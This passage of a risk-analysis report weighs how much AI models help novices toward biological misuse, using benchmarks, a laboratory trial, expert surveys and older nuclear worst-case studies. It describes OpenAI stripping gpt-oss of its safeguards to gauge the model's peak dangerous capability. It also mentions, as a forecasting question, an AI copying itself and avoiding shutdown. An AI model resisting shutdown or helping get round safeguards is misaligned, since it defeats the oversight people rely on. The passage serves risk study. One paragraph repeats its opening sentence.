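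Whether a model beats experts can depend on which human score is used as the expert baseline. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test of practical know-how that people outside the field would struggle to find. A consensus of experts scored 80%, while an individual at the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates scored 63%. Every model in the comparison scored between those two figures. OpenAI could accurately have reported either that its models beat most individual experts or that they fell short of the expert consensus.

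A good score also doesn't show that the model can carry out the work. The AI company Reflection tested several models on public chemistry questions for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Reflection warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

This kind of benchmark also tests the model without a user. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

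The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices evidently failed to get, or to use, much of the help the models could provide. If people learn to use the models better, uplift could rise without any new model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

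Laboratory work is a harder test than answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do it. Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, explains in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that models had begun to beat biology experts on benchmarks, but it was unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

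The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

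The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance to judge the trial by three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all the participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

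Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at about 86%. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it after the trial.

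The same statistical model that gave a factor of 1.4 per task puts the increase in success on the whole sequence of three core tasks at a factor of 1.3, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the factor of 1.4 three times would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples success. The lower figure probably reflects differences between tasks and between people. A person who is good at one task is more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI, and the AI help was uneven.

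The Hindustan Times article reports that the models gave no significant uplift, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points to a positive trend. Both descriptions of the results are accurate, because the trial was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

### What nine successes can't rule out

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

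The trial is more informative about very large effects. A rough calculation from the nine successes puts the true effect of AI on the completion rate between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. Righetti's threshold for laboratory coaching was a rise of 10 points among science graduates. The models of mid-2025 would therefore probably not have met it, though his threshold concerns a different virus and allows three months. The result is evidence against the assumption that those models could already turn typical novices into competent virus makers.

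But a worst-case estimate should focus on exceptional novices rather than typical ones. Suppose one science graduate in 1,000 could use a model to do something they could never have done alone. A group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person, yet there would be 20,000 of them among Righetti's 20 million science graduates with the means to try. The trial also couldn't show whether any of them would want to attack.

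The participants were also less persistent than a determined attacker might be, through no fault of their own. They could work on the tasks only during the sessions, which came to 156 hours at most. On the survey answers that Righetti used, most successes among science graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. And the AI group had only four hours of training in using the models. Some 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although that might have helped with problems at the bench. (People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone may not be the answer.)

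Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, and nobody had to carry out a whole project. The 6.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often a novice would succeed in secret. A real attacker's chance could be lower for these reasons or higher because of persistence, and the trial does not establish which effect is larger.

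The trial also tested only novices. Transformer reports that Google and Anthropic have asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models, and that models generally speed up experts' research but can confuse novices. Most of the biosecurity specialists it interviewed worried more about skilled attackers. Help for skilled attackers could make the largest attack worse as well as more likely, so testing only novices is a serious limitation for a worst-case estimate. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

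A large effect in the laboratory does not necessarily raise the overall risk by as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They thought this result would accompany a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That seems reasonable if many likely attackers already have the skills, or if most novices would fail at some other step. But the estimate rests on a judgement about how the steps combine, which the trial did not test.

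There appear to be no published results from laboratory trials of this kind with 2026 models. Reflection's evidence on its Beam model includes a small trial in which people wrote plans, but the result was inconclusive and nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. A clear answer would require a much larger trial. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. Recruiting that many would take time, and developers would probably have replaced the tested models before the results came out.

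### A model with its safeguards removed

A developer about to publish a model's weights can't wait for such a trial, and it has to consider users who will change the model. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers made the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity and then compared it with other models.

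The altered model performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was available only through OpenAI and which the company had rated below its High capability threshold in both fields. The altered model might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

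Here, "worst case" means the greatest ability that testers could draw out of an AI model, not a number of deaths or a probability. In a risk model that divides an attack into steps, such a test gives a rough ceiling on the help an attacker could get at each step, which a trial with ordinary novices can't provide. A ceiling is the right thing to look for with an open AI model, because one skilled person could improve the model and share the result with everyone else.

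The ceiling can still be too low, because outsiders can keep working on a published model for years with methods that OpenAI's team didn't have in 2025.

The comparison with o3 is also reassuring only if o3 itself poses little risk. OpenAI's own judgement placed o3 below the High threshold, but o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's test, so a weaker model can still give useful advice.

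Reflection relied on a similar comparison for Beam. It considered tests of the model's knowledge, independent work and refusals alongside its evidence from people, and concluded that the model's contribution to biological weapons was immaterial relative to the open models already available. This is an estimate of marginal risk, and its weakness is that the baseline changes with each release.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

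Much of the disagreement about the biological experiments concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a task or watching someone do it. If laboratory work depends on such knowledge, a chatbot could improve every written part of an attack and leave the physical part almost as hard as before. In a staged model, the physical part would be the one step whose 5% chance of success keeps the overall chance low.

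In a RAND essay, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that count on this barrier are flawed. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and argue that language models can describe what makes such a project succeed. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, models could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon.

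The dialogues are good evidence about the quality of the advice but much weaker evidence that a novice could follow it. The trial by Hong and colleagues later showed that novices can be far less able to follow advice than its quality suggests. The bomber's case proves that one person overcame the barrier, but to know how hard that is, we would also have to count the people who tried and failed.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, reach a similar view from their own laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't rely on people's inexperience to prevent it. The Hindustan Times article puts more weight on experience. It quotes Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, who says that releasing a deadly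 agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The article adds that nobody can learn from a textbook alone why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it, though it says that AI models are helping.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies to assess whether the assumed routes from AI to harm were sound and the tests robust. They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concerns, and called for more rigorous methods. This was a fair criticism of the research at the time, much of which measured whether people could find information or write a plan. But the review predates both o3 and the trial, and its finding that the evidence was immature gives little reason to think that the risk is small.

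The trial gives the sceptics some support, since the models did well on benchmarks but hardly helped in the laboratory. The details are less clear-cut. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The AI group struggled with a DNA assembly task partly because the models recommended the wrong materials, which is a failure of knowledge more than of manual skill.

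SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back, a repeat of the trial today might turn out differently. However, both groups in the trial called YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching than by reading. Nobody has yet shown that novices who get the better advice finish more of the work.

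The sceptics should change their minds if a larger trial with current models shows a clear benefit, especially if participants have to find their own materials and complete the whole sequence. More good benchmark scores should not persuade them, because they already accept that models can answer questions. Brent and McKelvey should change their minds if novices understand advice that specialists have confirmed is correct, but still fail in the lab about as often as people without it.

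A third group in the trial, given correct written instructions from a specialist but no AI model, would help to explain why participants failed. If this group failed as often as the others, hands-on skill would be a barrier, and better text from any source would be unlikely to help. If it did well while the AI group did poorly, the cause would be the models' poor advice, and developers should expect the protection this provides to disappear as the models improve.

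## Surveys of experts, and what to do when they disagree

A laboratory trial can improve the estimate of one factor in a risk model, but someone still has to judge what the result means for the chance of a catastrophe. Several organisations have asked specialists and forecasters to estimate that chance directly. They use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting numerical judgements from people who know the subject and recording how uncertain those judgements are.

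### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median specialist said 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 things AI models might prove able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change their estimates. The median specialist's estimate rose to 1.5% for several of them, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

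The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and harden the models against misuse, and the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. On these medians, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Nobody has seen them work against such a threat, so the estimate is based more on specialists' confidence in them than on their record.

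The specialists forecast poorly when AI would reach the listed abilities. Most expected it to happen between 2030 and 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, tested OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio and found that by April 2025 it could already match the best team of virologists. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second listed ability, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

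We can't conclude from the earlier conditional forecasts that the risk is now 1.5% a year. A specialist who thought the test result was five years away may have pictured a world in which AI was far ahead in everything else too, and given 1.5% for that world. Later answers fit this explanation. After o3's result was public, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. These were different people, so the comparison is rough, but we would expect a higher figure if specialists thought the test result alone raised the risk to 1.5%.

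Answers to the later survey also varied widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the 77 respondents gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved their estimates towards the group's instead of responding to the trial.

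### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT, reports much higher figures. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to late 2030.

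For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, assuming that nobody added safeguards specific to AI. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. That average fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the overall chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the overall chance would be about 85%. Some of the categories also overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, and if all the catastrophes tended to happen together, the chance of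 at least one could be little more than 21.5%.

These figures are means, while the epidemic surveys report medians. If four of five experts gave 5% and the fifth gave 85%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so the mean and median could be far apart here too.

The format may also have raised the answers. A person who starts by splitting 100 points evenly among five boxes has already put 20% on catastrophe. Anyone who uses whole points can't give a chance between zero and 1%, the range many of the epidemic forecasters would have chosen. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

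### Major harm by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters think it has an even chance of coming by 2035.

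The low threshold for deaths probably explains much of this. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, 50 deaths equal about $440 million, so an event would usually meet the death threshold long before the financial one. The forecasters also didn't mainly have misuse in mind. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors introduced by AI into critical infrastructure. People deliberately using AI as a weapon ranked lower, level with transport accidents.

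The panel gave much lower figures for a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years because of AI. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

Its forecasts of cybercrime are less dramatic but easier to check. In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion. The median expert expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. An insurer can't use these forecasts to estimate the cost of the largest single attack, but within a few years it can compare them with actual reported losses to see whether the panel tends to guess too high or too low.

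The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 American national security professionals, conducted between April and July 2026. 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050, so the median estimate was below 5%. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds that 25 specialists answered questions on chemical and biological weapons. About 70% expected AI to increase the risk of bioweapon development within three years or thought it already had. They disagreed about whether physical production is still the main obstacle and whether small groups or states are the greater threat.

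### Why the figures cannot be set side by side

| Survey | Harm | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | One year | 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI abilities (median specialist) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or a comparable intangible harm, from weapons and cyberattacks | Five years | 21% (mean) |
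| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion | To end of 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity | To 2050 | 1% or 5%, depending on AI progress (median expert) |
| Institute for Security and Technology | AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10 million deaths | To 2050 | At least 5%, according to 40% of respondents |

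The yearly estimates can be converted to five-year ones. If the chance in each year is *p*, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A yearly 0.3% becomes about 1.5%, and a yearly 1.5% becomes about 7.3%. The 21% in the MIT study is still about 14 times the lower figure and three times the higher one.

The surveys also cover different harms. On MIT FutureTech's full severity scale, a catastrophe can be a financial loss of $100 billion, a "global democratic collapse" or a total surveillance state, and experts had to use the highest level that applied. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe, though not as an epidemic. An epidemic that killed 200,000 people would count as a catastrophe only if another kind of harm, such as its cost, reached that level. In the institute's later survey, and probably in the first one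 too, "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, whose likelihood specialists have long disputed.

Definitions may not explain the whole disagreement, though. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance of a major event by 2050 and, if one occurred, a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about a 15% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or more. The MIT panel gave 21% for far greater harm, over a slightly shorter period, from weapons and cyberattacks alone. Counting intangible harms and using means instead of medians explain part of the gap. The wording may explain more, because the MIT panel was asked how likely a level of harm was over five years, without requiring a single event. A respondent could have added up five years of cybercrime losses, which would come to about $100 billion at the 2025 rate of losses reported to the FBI. But some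 of the gap is probably a real difference of opinion between the panels.

Even specialists in surveys can misdescribe their own question. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* concerns an earlier wave, whose results the institute had presented as the probability of rapid AI progress. The question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe the progress made as "rapid". A forecaster who was certain that 30% would do so should answer 30%, even though they would see no chance of a majority doing so. The LEAP team corrected its description and maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

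### A warning from 2005

In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 national security specialists. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about 29% and the chance of a major biological attack at about a third, and neither happened in that time.

The Lugar survey is weak evidence that specialists exaggerate, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Even if the estimates were exactly right, and the two risks were independent, there was nearly an even chance that neither attack would occur. The historical record, which was available when the specialists answered, gives a better reason for doubt. At a 29% chance per decade, the world would have had only about one chance in eight of getting from 1945 to 2005 without a nuclear attack. The specialists may have believed that the danger had grown since 2001, but they needed a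 strong argument for such a large change. A panel that gives a high figure for AI misuse soon after an alarming event needs one too.

### How to question experts

Most of these studies try to improve on simply asking people for a number. The MIT study, like SaferAI's on ransomware, used the Delphi method. Its experts answered anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 completed all three. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful person to dominate, and exchanging reasons helps people discover that they had understood a question differently. The risk is that experts move their answers towards the middle because it feels safer.

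Murray and colleagues used a modified form called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants make private estimates after the discussion, and the analyst combines these without needing a consensus.

Experts give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because thinking about the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence. They also state how confident they are that the range contains the true value, so that the analyst can convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 5 attacks a year, with a range of 2 to 10 and 60% confidence. The analyst can approximate a 90% interval by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives 0.5 to 12.5.

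Neither procedure gives more influence to experts with better judgment. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does, using test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. If an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 test questions, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert with only ten correct intervals is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tries. Cooke's method gives such an expert little or no weight. Among those who pass, it gives more weight to experts with narrower intervals, because a very wide interval is easy to get right but not very useful.

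The questions used to test experts have to resemble the real one, but analysts have no AI-assisted epidemics with known death tolls to ask about. Active Site's trial was a closer match than most alternatives could be. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its 77 respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes. Of the 15 who scored best, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. The median virologist had expected 40% of the AI group to complete the core laboratory tasks, but 5.2% did.

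Before the results came out, those 15 people had given a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. A quarter of them gave 0.01% or less, and a quarter gave 0.725% or more. Selecting the people who best understood the trial therefore lowered the estimate somewhat, but most of the disagreement remained. Knowing how novices will perform in a laboratory evidently helps only a little in estimating the risk of an outbreak.

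Longer track records don't favour one side either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares specialists and superforecasters on 38 questions from 2022 whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, but both underestimated progress in AI, and giving one group more weight than the other could not have corrected that shared error.

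Good experts are scarce, and SaferAI used simulated experts for most of its scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares simulated panels with two human panels that had worked on Murray and colleagues' cyber risk estimates. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by about 5 percentage points, less than the human panels differed from each other. The simulated panel imitated human experts impressively, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a specialist workshop, lists the lack of a true value to check estimates against as a central unsolved problem.

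### Combining three estimates

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a certain attack at 0.01%, 1% and 10%. An analyst who wants one figure has at least three reasonable choices.

Suppose three experts put the annual probability of an attack at 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The mean is about 3.7% and the median is 1%. To take the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst divides each probability by one minus that probability, which gives odds of 0.00010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The cube root of their product is 0.0048, which converts back to a probability of about 0.48%. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected deaths per year are about 37,000 using the mean, 10,000 using the median and 4,800 using the geometric mean of the odds, although the experts' estimates are the same in each case.

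The mean is right if the analyst thinks one of the three experts is correct but has no idea which. It depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the most worried expert said 30% instead of 10%, the mean would rise to 10.3%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 0.75% and the median wouldn't change. If the most sceptical expert said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.10%.

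The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are all estimating the same thing from similar evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median keeps a single extreme estimate from distorting the result. It is a reasonable default for a large panel, but it ignores how far apart the other estimates are. Righetti's reviewers had medians close to his own figures even though some of their ranges did not overlap.

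All three rules go wrong when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two people start from a 1% chance, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each will estimate about 9%, so any average of their estimates will also be about 9%. Someone with both pieces would estimate about 50%. An analyst can find out whether the experts' evidence is separate only by asking for their reasons as well as their numbers.

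Averaging best guesses also leaves out each expert's own doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The rest came from the uncertainty individual experts expressed about their own answers.

### Sceptics and worriers in one study

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, discussion should help. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which gave 169 participants incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. After four months neither side had materially changed the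 other's views.

Something similar happened with biology. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower chances of a biological catastrophe than specialists did. Natural pathogens were the exception, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for specialists. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about what people might do. Because of information hazards, the organisers put the questions on pathogens in a separate survey, so the two groups presumably had less chance to debate them.

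In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It ran an adversarial collaboration, which is a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute carry out together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This includes harm that AI systems start themselves, so the answers are not estimates of misuse. The study is relevant here because it tested whether careful discussion can settle this kind of dispute.

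Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

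Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. So the researchers looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030. To show what a fairly good one looks like, they describe a concerned participant who starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. (The two outcomes average to 25%, as they must, or the participant should already have changed the estimate.)

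Few questions would bring the sceptics and the concerned participants closer together. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap in a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics would take a demonstration seriously because they distrusted long theoretical arguments, and concerned participants would be reassured if years passed without one.

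Much of the dispute was about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

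These views came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Forecasting questions for 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

The groups were small, and staff at the project's funder helped choose the concerned participants, so the percentages can't be generalized to experts as a whole. The method was also demanding, and even a much longer discussion seems unlikely to produce agreement. The method was better at identifying what the sides disagree about, which can help a government decide what to study next.

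### When to keep the camps apart

The mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Neither describes what a typical member of either group believes. The median is even worse because it depends on how many experts are invited from each group. If 11 people say 0.12% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.12%, but inviting two more experts who say 20% would raise it to 20%.

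Pooling estimates is therefore most defensible when experts have answered the same question and their answers spread out around a centre, as random errors would. Even then, the analyst should publish the range. When the answers fall into clusters backed by different reasons, it is better to report each cluster's size, its estimate and the assumption that separates it from the others. In the worm survey, that assumption was mostly about whether states would release a worm, and a planner learns more from this than from an average.

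If an analyst reports the figures separately, an official who hears "0.12% or 20%" may pick the one that suits a decision already made. The analyst can make this less likely by showing what each figure would imply for the decision.

### Decisions without an agreed probability

The three experts mentioned earlier gave probabilities of 0.01%, 1% and 10%. If the attack would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve its probability, the safeguard would be worth $5 million a year on the first expert's estimate, $500 million on the second's and $5 billion on the third's.

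The analyst can instead calculate how likely the attack must be for the safeguard to pay for itself. The answer is $100 million divided by half of $100 billion, or 0.2% a year. All three pooled figures are above this, so the analyst doesn't need to decide which pooling rule is best. If the safeguard cost $400 million, the break-even point would be 0.8%, and it would be worth buying based on the mean or median but not the geometric mean. If it cost $4 million, it would be worth buying even on the sceptic's estimate.

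People may agree on a policy while disagreeing widely about the risk. One participant in the 2023 collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. In the survey of national security professionals, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. Each of them compared their own estimate with their own limit, so the result doesn't depend on them agreeing on a probability.

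When the camps do disagree about the policy, one option is minimax regret. The analyst works out how far each choice could fall short of the best alternative, which is its largest regret, and picks the choice for which this is smallest. Buying the $100 million safeguard wastes $95 million if the sceptic is right, while refusing it forgoes $4.9 billion if the most worried expert is right, so an analyst using this rule would buy it.

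The weakness of this rule is that the most extreme estimates determine its result. At a price of $4 billion, the largest regret from buying is almost $4 billion and the largest from refusing is $1 billion, so the rule favors refusing. If a fourth expert puts the chance at 50%, the regret from refusing could be $21 billion, and the rule favors buying whatever the other three think. Somebody has to decide whose estimates are credible enough to include, which brings back part of the original dispute.

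A government can also put off part of the decision by agreeing in advance what evidence would change it. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7% when they assumed that a repeat of the laboratory trial would find a fivefold benefit from AI. On those figures, a safeguard with a break-even point of 0.5% is not worth buying today but would be after such a result, and officials could commit now to buying it if that happens. This works only if both camps accept the trial as evidence about the risk. In the 2023 collaboration, the questions that would most change the sceptics' minds were largely different from those that would change the concerned group's, so a government might need more than one trigger.

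## Earlier government studies of worst cases in nuclear power and biology

Governments had to act on disputed worst-case estimates long before AI. Since the 1950s, American agencies have paid for studies of reactor accidents, bioterrorism and laboratory escapes. Public reviews of some of these studies by outside experts show in detail how such estimates go wrong and how a sponsor can influence them.

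### A death toll without a probability

In the mid-1950s, Congress was preparing a law on who would pay for a nuclear accident, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to study the question. The Commission published the study in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740.

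Brookhaven's team took a typical reactor of the time and assumed the worst, including a failure of both the cooling and the containment. It calculated that such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Much less work went into estimating the probability. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the commission polled experts, put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Wellock is the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the earlier commission's regulatory work.

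Critics of nuclear power could therefore quote a precise death toll, while the commission could answer only with a guess. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Reactors had become larger, so the new figures were far worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

The commission tried to put the update in context with two estimates of the probability of a major accident. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, concluded from the short operating record that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with some failure data, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. At 45,000 deaths per accident, each reactor would cause up to 90 expected deaths a year under the first estimate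 and almost none under the second. Regulatory staff considered the second estimate useless.

The commission did not publish the update. It released the document only in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

### What the sponsor wanted from WASH-1400

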